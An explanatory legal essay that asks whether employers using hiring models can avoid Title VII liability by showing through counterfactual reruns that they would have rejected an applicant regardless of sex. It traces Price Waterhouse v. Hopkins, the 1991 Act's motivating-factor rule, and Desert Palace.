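# Same-decision defences and counterfactual tests: can an operator escape liability by showing its model would have decided the same way without a protected attribute?

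## What is a same-decision defence, and what would it mean for a model?

An employer runs a woman's job application through a hiring model, a program that turns each application into a score, and rejects her. She later learns that the model used her sex to calculate her score, and she sues. The employer admits this but argues that it would have rejected her anyway because her score was so low.

In a same-decision defence, the defendant tries to prove that it would have reached the same result without the forbidden reason. American courts have heard this argument for decades about human managers, whose decisions nobody can rerun. A model can be run again, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a way to do this in an applicant tracking system, the software that employers use to sort applications. For each candidate, the method takes the inputs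 that carry information about a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids a decision-maker to act on) and resets them to a common baseline. It then runs the application through the same system again and measures how far the score moves. If a rejected candidate's new score still falls short, the employer seems to have its proof. Whether it does, and how much that proof would help the employer, depends on what the law means by a cause and on who has to convince the court.

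### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* is the main US statute on discrimination at work. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it and publishes its text. The statute's central ban covers refusing to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Treating someone worse because of a protected attribute is called disparate treatment.

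Title VII also bans disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. A minimum height for warehouse staff would be an example because it excludes more women than men. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent in these cases. European lawyers make much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains.

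Disparate impact cases are about groups. The plaintiff shows that a hiring practice harms one group more than others, and the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes as a different process that would serve the employer's goals equally well with less harm to the group. The basic measurement is a ratio of selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), for instance, compared how often hiring algorithms from the company pymetrics recommended applicants of different races, and checked the ratios against the EEOC's threshold of 0.8. These ratios can't show whether a particular applicant would have been selected if her race had been different. The same-decision defence addresses that question,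 so it belongs to disparate treatment cases, where one person challenges one decision.

Federal policy has lately put more weight on disparate treatment. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reported that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had rejected the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact. In the office's view, liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". By October 2026 the EEOC was close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute still bans disparate impact, but plaintiffs can expect less federal help in enforcing the ban.

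Scholars have worried that algorithms would largely escape disparate-treatment claims. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* explains that developers seldom set out to discriminate and that their models often do not take a protected attribute as an input. By the same reasoning, a model that does take one is vulnerable to such a claim. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) notes that people often interpret the ban on disparate treatment as barring algorithms from using a protected attribute as a direct input.

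The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once used a formula that made women pay more than men into its pension fund, because women on average live longer. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, and it relied on that ruling in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. An employer also can't justify such a formula by showing that it is good business, because Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. An employer whose model openly used sex therefore has few defences left, and an obvious one to try is that it would have rejected the applicant anyway.

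### But-for causes and motivating factors

In the ordinary legal sense, an employer rejects someone "because of" her sex only if her sex is a but-for cause, a factor without which the result would have been different. The test in *Bostock* is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

This test is broader than it may sound, because one event can have several but-for causes. The Court gives the example of a car crash in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to another factor that contributed, even a more important one. But the test misses cases where the lawful reasons alone would have led the employer to reject the application. Sex is then not a but-for cause of the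 rejection, even if it was also one of the employer's reasons.

Since 1991, Title VII has given plaintiffs a second way to establish liability, which partly closes the gap. They can show that sex was a motivating factor, meaning that it played a part in the decision, whether or not it changed the result. The Court in *Bostock* called this the "more forgiving standard". Lawyers call a case mixed-motive when a lawful and a forbidden reason both contributed to the decision.

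In a same-decision defence, the plaintiff has shown that sex played a part in the decision, and the employer tries to show that it was not a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would have been the same without it.

### Who has to prove it

The same-decision defence is an affirmative defence, which means the defendant has to raise and prove it, and it can succeed even when the plaintiff has proved everything her claim requires. The defendant therefore carries the burden of persuasion and loses on this point if the evidence is evenly balanced.

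The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay. HR Dive, a trade publication, described this standard as "more likely than not". An employer therefore needs to show only that its model would probably have rejected the applicant anyway, not that it certainly would have.

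The order of the questions is easiest to see in the Ninth Circuit's *10.2 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment*, a model instruction for juries from the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. It comes with a sample verdict form:

1. Has the plaintiff proved that the employer rejected her because of her sex or, in the alternative version, that her sex was a motivating factor? If not, the employer wins.
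2. Has the employer proved that a lawful reason also motivated the decision? If not, the jury goes on to damages.
3. Has the employer proved that it would have made the same decision even if her sex had played no role? If so, the jury awards no damages. If not, it goes on to consider them.

The employer needs a lawful reason that actually influenced the decision, so a good reason that it thought of afterwards is not enough.

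The first question matters too, because the Ninth Circuit commentary says a plaintiff should be allowed to choose between the two versions. If she proves but-for cause, she has in effect already proved that the employer would not have made the same decision, so the defence adds little. The defence matters when she proves only a motivating factor.

### How a model reaches a decision

A scoring model combines facts about an applicant, such as her experience, qualifications and test answers, into a numerical score. In the simplest kind, each fact has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. Developers commonly set the weights with a training procedure, which adjusts them until the scores fit past data, such as records of which earlier recruits did well. Somebody then picks a cutoff. Applicants who score at or above it go forward, and the rest are rejected.

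So an input can change the score without changing the decision. Losing five points could get an applicant just above the cutoff rejected, but an applicant far below it would have been rejected anyway.

A person may look at the scores before anyone is rejected, but often nobody does. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey in which 73% of employers said they use AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before any human review, so those applications are rejected on the score and cutoff alone.

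The operator is the employer, lender or other body that uses a model to make or support decisions about people, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies the model. Employers often buy their models from vendors, and one vendor can serve many operators. The pymetrics recommendations in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, for example, influenced hiring for many positions at many separate employers.

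The best-known American lawsuit about hiring models is against a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Sellers reported that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss several of the claims, including one that the software treats gaps in an applicant's employment history as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

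Workday says that protected traits never entered the calculation. That denial differs from a same-decision defence, which a defendant needs only if the denial fails.

The case has also tested whether a vendor can be liable. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts an earlier ruling in which the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed over traditional hiring functions to its tools, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. This matters because Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. Operators also remain at risk of liability. An attorney whom Sellers quotes takes the EEOC's position to be that the employer will be liable for a vendor's mistakes. The company that has to defend a decision in court may therefore not be the one that can rerun the model.

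### Three applicants

Suppose a model scores each applicant, subtracts 5 points if the applicant is a woman, and accepts anyone whose final score is 70 or more. Three women apply.

| Applicant | Score before the subtraction | Score after it | Result with the subtraction | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 80 | 75 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Second woman | 73 | 68 | Rejected | Accepted |
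| Third woman | 60 | 55 | Rejected | Rejected |

The model used sex in the same way in all three calculations, but this changed only one result. In general, the penalty changes the outcome only for women who score at least 70 but less than 75 before the subtraction. A bigger penalty would widen that band and change the result for more women.

The example is much simpler than real life. It has an explicit line for sex, whereas a real model is more likely to pick up sex through a proxy, an input such as a name or a career gap that carries information about it. The example also uses a fixed cutoff. If the operator took the ten best applicants instead, the result for one woman would depend on the other applicants' scores, and removing the subtraction for her alone might give a different result from removing it for every woman.

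The operator in the example knows about the subtraction, which establishes intent. Under *Bostock*, an employer who deliberately sets up a rule that makes hiring depend on sex breaks the law, regardless of what it knows about the individual applicants.

Title VII separately bans adjusting the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of sex. If the model's score counts as such a test, taking 5 points off every woman's score looks very much like a violation. The provision that limits remedies after a same-decision showing refers only to motivating-factor claims. The example leaves the test-score ban aside, so the subtraction raises only the ordinary question of disparate treatment.

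The first woman passed, so she has no rejection to challenge. Sex was a but-for cause of the second woman's rejection because she would have passed without the subtraction. A same-decision defence therefore fails on the facts. The third woman's case is harder because the model lowered her score for being a woman, but she would have failed anyway. There are three possible legal answers to her claim.

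A court could find no violation if the operator proves that she would have failed even without the subtraction, in which case she loses outright. Four justices took this view in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in a passage the Supreme Court later quoted in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), which FindLaw reproduces.

A court could find a violation but limit the remedies, as Congress provided in Title VII in 1991 for motivating-factor claims. Under that rule, the court may declare that the operator broke the law, order it to stop using the subtraction and make it pay some of the applicant's legal costs. The court may not award her damages or order the operator to hire her.

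Or it could find a full violation, in which case the operator's proof is not a defence and the third woman can ask for the same kinds of remedy as the second. How much money a court would award her for a job she would not have got is a separate question.

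## What did Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins decide?

The first of those answers, under which the third woman loses outright, comes from the case of Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. The firm declined to make her a partner. It had real complaints about how she treated staff, but some partners also thought a woman should not behave as she did. The courts had to decide who wins when nobody can tell which reason made the difference.

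### The partnership decision

Hopkins worked in Washington, managing consulting projects for federal agencies. The partners in her office proposed her for partnership in 1982 and praised her part in a two-year effort to win a $25 million State Department contract. The trial judge later found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of securing major contracts.

The firm invited all its partners to comment in writing on each candidate. An Admissions Committee reviewed the comments, interviewed the partners who had sent them and made a recommendation to the firm's Policy Board. The board could submit a candidate to a vote of the whole partnership, reject her, or hold her candidacy over to the next year. It followed no fixed guidelines, so no set number of favourable comments guaranteed admission.

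Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership. The firm admitted 47, rejected 21 and put 20, including Hopkins, on hold, according to the main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Of the 32 partners who commented on her, 13 supported her, three wanted to put her on hold, eight wanted to reject her and eight said they did not know enough to judge. Gesell (1990), in *Hopkins v. Price Waterhouse*, counted seven women among the firm's 662 partners in July 1984.

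One partner called Hopkins "macho". Another wrote that she "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third advised "a course at charm school". Some of these remarks came from her supporters. Thomas Beyer, the partner who had to explain the board's decision to her, told her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely", wear make-up and jewellery, and have her hair styled.

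The complaints about Hopkins's manner were also genuine. Supporters and opponents alike described her as sometimes harsh and impatient with staff, and partners had raised the problem with her long before 1982. Judge Gesell, who tried the case, found that the firm had not invented these complaints as a pretext and that it could properly consider how candidates got on with people. The firm had made partners of some men with similar failings, but he found that they had strengths she lacked.

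He also found that stereotypes about women had shaped some of the comments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed as a non-party, he reasoned that individual partners may have stereotyped Hopkins unconsciously, but that the firm consciously maintained a system that gave weight to their comments.

Gesell wrote that, because of Hopkins's problems with staff and peers, he could not say she would have become a partner without the stereotyping. He still ruled for her on liability. The firm could have avoided orders such as back pay by proving that it would have put her on hold anyway. But he required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than a preponderance, and the firm had not produced it. The appeals court agreed on the standard of proof but held that meeting it would clear the firm of liability altogether.

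Other federal appeals courts were using different rules. Four required the plaintiff to prove that the employer would have decided in her favour but for the discrimination. Four others let the employer escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the discrimination, and two let that proof affect only the remedy. The Supreme Court took the case to resolve the disagreement.

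### Four opinions

No opinion at the Supreme Court had the support of five justices. Justice Brennan wrote for a plurality of four, the largest group on the winning side. He read the ban on decisions made "because of" sex to mean that sex must be irrelevant to employment decisions. In his view, an employer that considers both sex and lawful factors has decided because of both, even if it would have made the same decision without considering sex.

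But Brennan saw a second purpose in Title VII, which was to leave employers free to reject people for any reason other than the few Congress had ruled out. He therefore concluded that an employer is not liable if it proves that it would have made the same decision without taking sex into account. He rejected Hopkins's argument that this proof should reduce only what a court could award her.

Justice White agreed with the outcome but not with all the reasoning. He thought an earlier case about a teacher's free speech already provided the right procedure, and he saw no need to decide whether that procedure was but-for causation "in another guise". He would require the plaintiff to show that the unlawful motive was a substantial factor.

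Justice O'Connor thought that "because of" plainly meant but-for causation, since Congress wanted to ban discriminatory acts, not discriminatory thoughts. But she recognised that a plaintiff may be unable to prove such causation. She imagined Hopkins sitting in the hall outside the room where the partners met. Hopkins hears some of them make sexist remarks on their way in, and afterwards one of them tells her that her sex was a major reason for the result. She has no way to find out what they would have decided if they had ignored her sex.

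O'Connor would therefore require the employer to prove that it would have made the same decision, but only after the plaintiff produced direct evidence that the decision-makers relied substantially on her sex. Stray remarks and comments from people who had no part in the decision would not be enough. Without direct evidence, the usual order of proof from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) would apply, which leaves the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff.

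Justice Kennedy dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia. He argued that the plaintiff must prove but-for causation in every case, and that Hopkins had failed to do so because Gesell could not say that she would have become a partner without the stereotyping. Kennedy would have ordered judgment for the firm.

### Two forces and one moving object

Brennan used an example from physics to show what was wrong with a pure but-for test. Two forces push an object, and either alone would have moved it. If one force is removed, the object still moves, so neither force is a but-for cause. If only but-for causes count, then nothing caused the object to move, and Brennan wrote that this "cannot be so."

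A crude hiring model could create the same puzzle. Suppose it rejects every woman and also everyone who scores below 70. A woman who scores 60 would still have been rejected if she were a man with the same score or a woman with a higher one, so neither her sex nor her score is a but-for cause of her rejection.

The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar point with an example about votes. A partnership rejects any candidate who gets at least four negative votes. If a candidate gets two because she is a woman and three because of her personality, the two discriminatory votes are a but-for cause, since without them she would have had only three. If she instead gets four because she is a woman and five because of her personality, the discriminatory votes are enough to defeat her, but they are not a but-for cause, because the other five would have defeated her anyway. A pure but-for test therefore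 gives her a weaker claim in the second case, where she faces both more discrimination and more lawful opposition.

The department proposed a wider test from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. A motive would count as a cause if it was sufficient by itself to produce the decision, or if it was a necessary part of some set of motives that were sufficient together. Under this test, the four discriminatory votes would be a cause of the candidate's defeat.

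Kennedy had a good reply to the physics example. Brennan used it to show that sex was a cause of the decision. But if the employer's lawful reason was sufficient alone, the employer would have made the same decision without considering sex, and Brennan's own rule would free it from liability. Kennedy thought the statute left no room for this, because the employer either had decided because of sex and broken the law, or had not.

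Brennan answered that sex could be a factor when the decision was made even if the result would have been the same without it. That account of causes is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a decision made because of sex should be lawful under a statute that forbids such decisions. Brennan's only argument for that was the employer's freedom of choice.

To avoid the problem, the Justice Department had suggested that a court find a violation in the case of the nine votes, then limit the remedy if the employer proved it would have made the same decision anyway. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation under the wider test, whereas Hopkins wanted liability whenever sex played any part. The Court adopted neither version, though Congress separated liability from remedies in 1991.

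### Why the employer has to prove it

Brennan and White both relied on *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), in which a public school teacher claimed that the board had refused to rehire him because he had exercised his right to free speech. The Court did not want a teacher to be better off for having spoken than if he had kept quiet, since a teacher with a poor record could then use his speech to protect his job. It therefore required the teacher to show that his speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could then win if it showed, on the preponderance standard, that it would have refused to rehire him even if he had not spoken.

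That reasoning supports having a defence, but not making the employer prove it. For that, Brennan relied on *NLRB v. Transportation Management Corp.* (1983), in which an employer had fired a worker partly out of hostility to his union activity. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, required employers in this position to prove that they would have taken the same action anyway, and the Court upheld its rule. The Court reasoned that the employer was a wrongdoer and that it was fair for him to bear the risk that his legal and illegal motives could not be separated, "because he knowingly created the risk".

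O'Connor found the same idea in tort law. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a California case, two people carelessly fired guns and one of the shots hit the plaintiff, who could not prove who had fired it. The court made the defendants prove that they had not caused the injury, because the plaintiff had shown that both had done wrong and the remaining uncertainty was not his fault.

Kennedy replied that neither Supreme Court precedent settled the meaning of Title VII, because *Mt. Healthy* concerned the Constitution and in *Transportation Management* the Court had deferred to an agency's reading of a different statute. He was right that the Court had a choice, but his distinctions do not answer the argument about fairness, which applies to an employer who acts on sex as much as to one who acts on union membership. It is harder to say whether an employer "knowingly" created the risk if it bought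 a model without realising that the model used sex.

### What had a majority

Because the justices split in this way, it takes some counting to work out what the U.S. Supreme Court decided.

| Proposition | Justices in favour | Others |
|---|---|---|
| The employer must prove the same decision once the plaintiff shows that sex was a substantial factor | Six: Brennan's four, White and O'Connor | Kennedy's three disagreed |
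| A preponderance of the evidence is enough | The same six | Kennedy's three would not have shifted the burden at all |
| An employer that proves the same decision is not liable | The same six | Kennedy's three agreed that there is no liability without but-for causation |
| "Because of" means but-for causation | Four: O'Connor and Kennedy's three | Brennan's four disagreed; White saw no need to discuss it |
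| The plaintiff needs direct evidence to shift the burden | O'Connor | Brennan's four set no such limit; White did not mention one |
| The employer should usually offer objective evidence | Brennan's four | White and Kennedy's three disagreed; O'Connor did not address it |

The defence therefore had solid support, although the justices disagreed about the theory of causation behind it. O'Connor's requirement of direct evidence had a weaker basis, because Brennan's four votes and White's made a majority of five without it, though Kennedy described it as part of the Court's holding.

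### What the employer has to show

Brennan's opinion, which gives the fullest account of what the defence requires, applied the usual preponderance standard. He reasoned that courts generally demand stronger proof only when the government seeks to take drastic action against a person, such as deporting him or ending his parental rights. *Mt. Healthy* and *Transportation Management* had also used the ordinary standard, and Brennan was unwilling to treat sex discrimination as more or less serious than punishing people for their speech or union membership.

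This made the defence easier, but Brennan's other requirements narrowed it. The lawful reason must have played a part at the time of the decision, as in the Ninth Circuit's verdict form. In the earlier example of the three applicants, the cutoff of 70 would qualify because the model applied it to everyone. The third woman's lack of a degree would qualify only if the model or a person had actually considered it at the time.

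The lawful reason must also have been sufficient on its own. Price Waterhouse had convinced Gesell that Hopkins's abrasiveness was a legitimate concern, but this did not establish the defence, because every mixed-motive case involves some legitimate concern. The firm had to show that it would have put her on hold for her abrasiveness even if no partner had judged her by a stereotype.

The employer must prove that it would have made the same decision, not just that the decision would have been justified. An employer may have good grounds for rejecting someone and still be willing to accept them. Price Waterhouse had admitted men who lacked interpersonal skills because it valued their other qualities. Showing that a reasonable firm could have rejected Hopkins would therefore not prove that Price Waterhouse would have done so.

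Brennan added that in most cases the employer "should be able to present some objective evidence" of what it would probably have decided without the unlawful motive. White objected that the employer's credible testimony that it would have acted on the lawful motive alone should be enough proof, if that motive gave ample grounds for the decision. He thought this was even clearer where the employer had denied any unlawful motive but the court had found one.

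Brennan called this suggestion "baffling". A court in that position has just rejected the employer's account of its own motives, so it has little reason to give special weight to the employer's account of what those motives would have led it to do. His argument was the stronger one for that situation. But White required only testimony that the court found credible, and a court that disbelieved the employer about one motive could disbelieve it about the other. Brennan and White really differed over an employer whose testimony persuades the judge but who has no other evidence.

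### The remand

The Supreme Court sent the case back to Gesell to apply the lower standard of proof. He offered to hear new evidence, but both sides declined. Price Waterhouse argued that the existing record, including his earlier findings, proved that it would have put Hopkins on hold regardless of her sex.

Some evidence supported the firm. Hopkins had received more negative comments than any other candidate that year, including complaints from her supporters. The Admissions Committee had wavered between putting her on hold and rejecting her. Gesell had once written that he could not say she would have become a partner without the stereotyping. The firm claimed that this sentence settled the matter in its favour unless the evidence was exactly balanced.

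Gesell called that "advocacy, not proof". His earlier sentence had meant only that neither side had persuaded him. The Supreme Court had lowered the standard, but the burden was still on the firm, and he remained unpersuaded. The firm had not separated the comments that reflected stereotypes from those that did not, or called an expert to help him do so. It had not brought in the partners who had criticised Hopkins so that he could assess their motives. The record did not detail what was said about her in meetings of the committee or the board. Some female staff had also complained about her, but the firm had not addressed whether their views reflected stereotypes about how women should behave.

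To work out what the firm would have decided without stereotyping, Gesell needed to know how much of the apparently neutral criticism would have remained. Deleting the openly sexist comments would not have been enough. A partner who called Hopkins abrasive might have been describing her behaviour accurately, or he might have been objecting to behaviour he would have tolerated in a man.

The appeals court upheld Gesell's ruling. Edwards (1990), in *Ann B. Hopkins v. Price Waterhouse*, wrote that Gesell had followed the Supreme Court's instructions exactly when he resolved the doubt against the employer. The dispute over objective evidence did not matter, because Gesell had not found the firm's evidence credible enough even for White's approach. Judge Henderson reluctantly joined the result. She thought the evidence "all but overwhelming" that Hopkins's own personality explained the decision,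 but an appeals court could not overturn a trial judge's plausible reading of the facts merely because it would have read them differently.

Kennedy had predicted that the burden of persuasion would matter only when the evidence was too evenly balanced for either side to win. Hopkins's case turned out to be one of those. Gesell's uncertainty defeated the firm's defence under the majority's rule, but it would have defeated Hopkins's claim under Kennedy's.

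Nobody had proved that Hopkins would have become a partner in 1983 without discrimination, but because the firm had failed to prove otherwise, the courts treated it as established when deciding the remedy. Gesell ordered the firm to admit her from 1 July 1990, with the average pay of the consultants who had joined the partnership seven years earlier. The firm objected that a court could not force it to accept a partner, but Edwards rejected this because Title VII aims to put victims of discrimination where they would have been without it.

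Hopkins also won $371,175 in back pay, including interest, and $422,460 for her lawyers' fees and costs. She had asked for $682,481 in back pay, but Gesell reduced it, mainly because he thought she had not tried hard enough to find comparable work after leaving. He also forbade the firm to retaliate against her. He refused to order it to adopt a written policy against stereotyping or to screen future comments about women, because he thought the court would then have to supervise an area too hard to define. Hopkins went back to the firm, and later wrote about the case and her return in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (Hopkins, 2005).

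## What did Congress change in 1991, and what does the defence still save?

Price Waterhouse lost, but the rule from its case would have cleared any employer that proved it would have made the same decision without considering the protected attribute. Sullivan, in *Making Too Much of Too Little*, quotes a House committee's complaint that the effect was "to permit prohibited employment discrimination to escape sanction". President Bush vetoed a first bill to change the law in 1990, but a second became the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Since then, an employer that proves the same-decision defence in a motivating-factor case has still broken the law, but it avoids most of the usual remedies.

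### The two provisions

Congress dealt with liability in section 703(m) of Title VII and with remedies in section 706(g)(2)(B). Under section 703(m), a plaintiff establishes a violation by demonstrating that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in an employment practice, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". If the employer then demonstrates that it would have decided the same way without that factor, section 706(g)(2)(B) bars the court from awarding her damages or back pay, or ordering the employer to hire, reinstate or promote her. The court may still declare that the employer broke the law, issue a limited injunction and award some of her legal costs.

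The EEOC (2009) explains, in guidance that dates from 1992, that a party must carry the burden of persuasion to "demonstrate" something. The plaintiff therefore has to prove that the protected attribute was a motive for the decision, and the employer has to prove that it would have made the same decision without it.

Sullivan points out that this went further than any of the six justices who ruled for Hopkins did. Both houses of Congress also rejected amendments that would have required plaintiffs to show that discrimination was a "major contributing factor".

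The same Act also increased employers' potential liability. It allows victims of intentional discrimination to seek compensatory damages for harms such as emotional pain, and punitive damages if the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to their rights (EEOC, *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, 1991). It caps the two together, excluding back pay, at $50,000 per plaintiff for an employer with 15 to 100 staff, rising to $300,000 for one with more than 500.

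### The third applicant under each law

The third woman in the running example scored 60, lost 5 points for being a woman and missed the cutoff of 70. The table shows what she could get if the operator proves she would have failed anyway, and what she could get if it does not.

| | 1989 law, same decision proved | 1991 law, same decision proved | 1991 law, same decision not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
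| Is the operator liable? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the court declare that it broke the law? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the court order it to stop the subtraction? | No | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Can she recover her lawyers' fees? | No | Only for work on the motivating-factor claim | Yes, a reasonable fee |
| Can she get damages or back pay? | No | No | Yes, with a cap on damages |
| Can the court order the operator to hire her? | No | No | Yes |

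Liability does not seem to depend on the size of the subtraction. Sullivan imagines an employer who rates applicants out of 100 and subtracts one point from every woman's score. He thinks this would make sex a motivating factor even if it rarely changed a decision. He cites another law professor, Martin Katz, who reads "motivating factor" to cover any factor with some tendency to influence the result. This reading also covers the third woman, for whom 5 points made no difference, because it requires only that the subtraction tend to influence results.

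Andrew Verstein, a legal scholar, suggests that the word "motivating" might imply a minimum strength, which would excuse employers for very small amounts of bias. Sullivan doubts this, because even a small amount is enough to decide a close case. His answer is convincing for a scoring model, where one point separates a pass from a fail.

The EEOC gave its investigators examples of when an employer's proof should succeed and when it should fail. In one, a store manager fires an Iranian sales clerk after customers object to his nationality. The manager has also just discovered that the clerk lied about his experience, and the store fires everyone who does that, so the clerk gets only the limited remedies. In another, a manager who thinks women can't do a job refuses to promote a woman to it. The employer points to her lack of experience, but it has given comparable promotions to people with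 less experience, so the EEOC would seek full remedies for her.

A model's cutoff works like the store's policy if the operator never makes exceptions. If recruiters sometimes advance applicants who score 60 despite the cutoff, the operator is closer to the second employer, and rerunning the model will not prove what would have happened to the third woman.

A reason the employer discovers later helps it less. Suppose it learns only after rejecting an applicant that she lied about a degree. In the EEOC's view this is not a mixed-motive case, because the lie played no part in the decision. The employer would not have to hire her, but it would owe back pay and compensatory damages for the time before it found out. An operator that searches old applications for new grounds of rejection may therefore reduce what it owes, but does not gain a same-decision defence.

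### The lawyers' fees

Congress had a practical reason to preserve attorney's fees. Ferguson (2022), in *One Bad Apple May Spoil the Bunch*, quotes a federal court in Maryland, which reasoned in 1994 that few lawyers would take mixed-motive cases if they risked losing their fees as well as any share of damages. The court thought plaintiffs should recover the full cost of enforcing the law, but nothing for themselves.

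Employers have argued that courts should reduce the plaintiff's attorney's fees after a mixed-motive verdict. In *Snell v. Reno Hilton Resort* (1996), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, the employer compared such a verdict to an award of nominal damages, a token sum for a plaintiff who has proved no injury that money should compensate. Title VII provides only that a court "may" award fees, so neither the plaintiff nor her lawyer can count on the full amount.

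### An order to change the model

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction telling a human manager not to discriminate mostly repeats what the law already requires, and it is hard to check whether the manager obeys. The 5-point subtraction is a line in a program, so the operator can delete it and an expert can confirm that it is gone. An injunction would be harder to write for a model that had learned to use proxies for sex, because there would be no single line to delete.

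The court's power to stop the practice may matter more than the damages it can't award. An order to delete the subtraction would help every later woman who scores at least 70 but less than 75. If 40 such women apply each year, the order would change 40 results a year. Damages would go only to the third woman, who would have failed anyway.

It is less clear that the third woman could get the order. The EEOC noted that courts had refused injunctions to Title VII plaintiffs who had left their jobs and either did not seek reinstatement or could not get it, because an injunction would not benefit them personally. A successful same-decision defence rules out reinstatement. The EEOC warned that if courts applied the same reasoning to mixed-motive cases, a plaintiff who had left would get only a declaration and her fees, and the 1991 rule would lose much of its deterrent effect. A rejected applicant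 seems to face the same problem unless she plans to apply again.

The EEOC expects to do better when it brings the case itself, because it acts for the public as well as for the victim. It argues that the discrimination could resume as long as the people responsible still work there. This argument is even stronger for a model in daily use, because the next woman to apply will also lose 5 points. If the operator withdrew the model during the lawsuit, the EEOC could cite a federal appeals court's warning that a defendant who stops voluntarily may be free to start again after the case ends. If the EEOC's investigation found the second woman, whose result the subtraction did change, it could seek full relief for her.

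An injunction would bind only the defendant. If a vendor had supplied the same model to 50 employers, an order against one would leave the other 49 free to keep using it until someone sued them or the vendor.

### Proving the motive without direct evidence

The 1991 Act did not mention Justice O'Connor's requirement of direct evidence, and many courts went on applying it. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Relaxes Proof Requirements in EEO Cases* recounts that a hotel fired Catharina Costa after a fight with a male employee. The trial judge gave the jury a mixed-motive instruction over the hotel's objection that Costa had no direct evidence of discrimination, and the jury found for her.

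The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Costa. It held that a plaintiff needs only enough evidence, direct or circumstantial, for a reasonable jury to find that sex was more likely than not a motivating factor. The EEOC then withdrew the parts of its 1992 guidance that called for direct evidence.

O'Connor had in mind something close to an admission by the people who made the decision. If a model has learned to use sex without its operator's knowledge, there may be nobody who can make one. After *Desert Palace*, the plaintiff can rely on patterns in the model's scores instead.

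Sullivan argues that lower courts have nevertheless restored much of the old requirement by dismissing biased comments as "stray remarks". In one case, a supervisor had said that women did not belong in the workplace, and the court held this insufficient because he had said it three years before he fired the plaintiff. This should be less of an obstacle for plaintiffs who challenge a model, since their evidence would concern the calculation that led to the rejection.

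### Why plaintiffs rarely use the 1991 rule

Sullivan supported the 1991 change but now calls it "a noble failure". By his count, courts in 2018 cited *McDonnell Douglas*, the older framework that keeps the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff, 3,455 times and *Desert Palace* 103 times. Citations are a crude measure, because a court can apply the 1991 rule without citing *Desert Palace*, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than thirty to one. Plaintiffs do not seem to have started winning more often either. One study he cites found that they won 15% of job discrimination cases in federal trial courts from 1979 to 2006, compared with 51% in other kinds of case.

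One explanation is the risk of a compromise verdict. Sullivan discusses a lawsuit against Exel over a woman's lost promotion. The evidence that her manager was biased against women was strong, but the company also had a sympathetic reason for its choice. If the jury had to choose between the two motives, it might well have picked the bias, which would have entitled her to full remedies. With the option to accept both, it could have found that the company discriminated but would have made the same decision anyway, which would have left her with no money. The company also had a reason to avoid giving the jury that option, because it made it easier for the jury to find that the company had discriminated.

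The rule also sets lawyers' interests against their clients'. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway, the plaintiff gets no compensation, but the court can still make the employer pay her lawyer. Mark Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa, called the motivating-factor claim a "Trojan horse" and doubted that many plaintiffs would want to go through a trial on those terms. This does not fully explain why more plaintiffs do not use the 1991 rule, which Sullivan finds surprising. He admits that most cases settle, and that a plaintiff can use the rule to get past an employer's early attempt to end the case without committing herself to it at trial.

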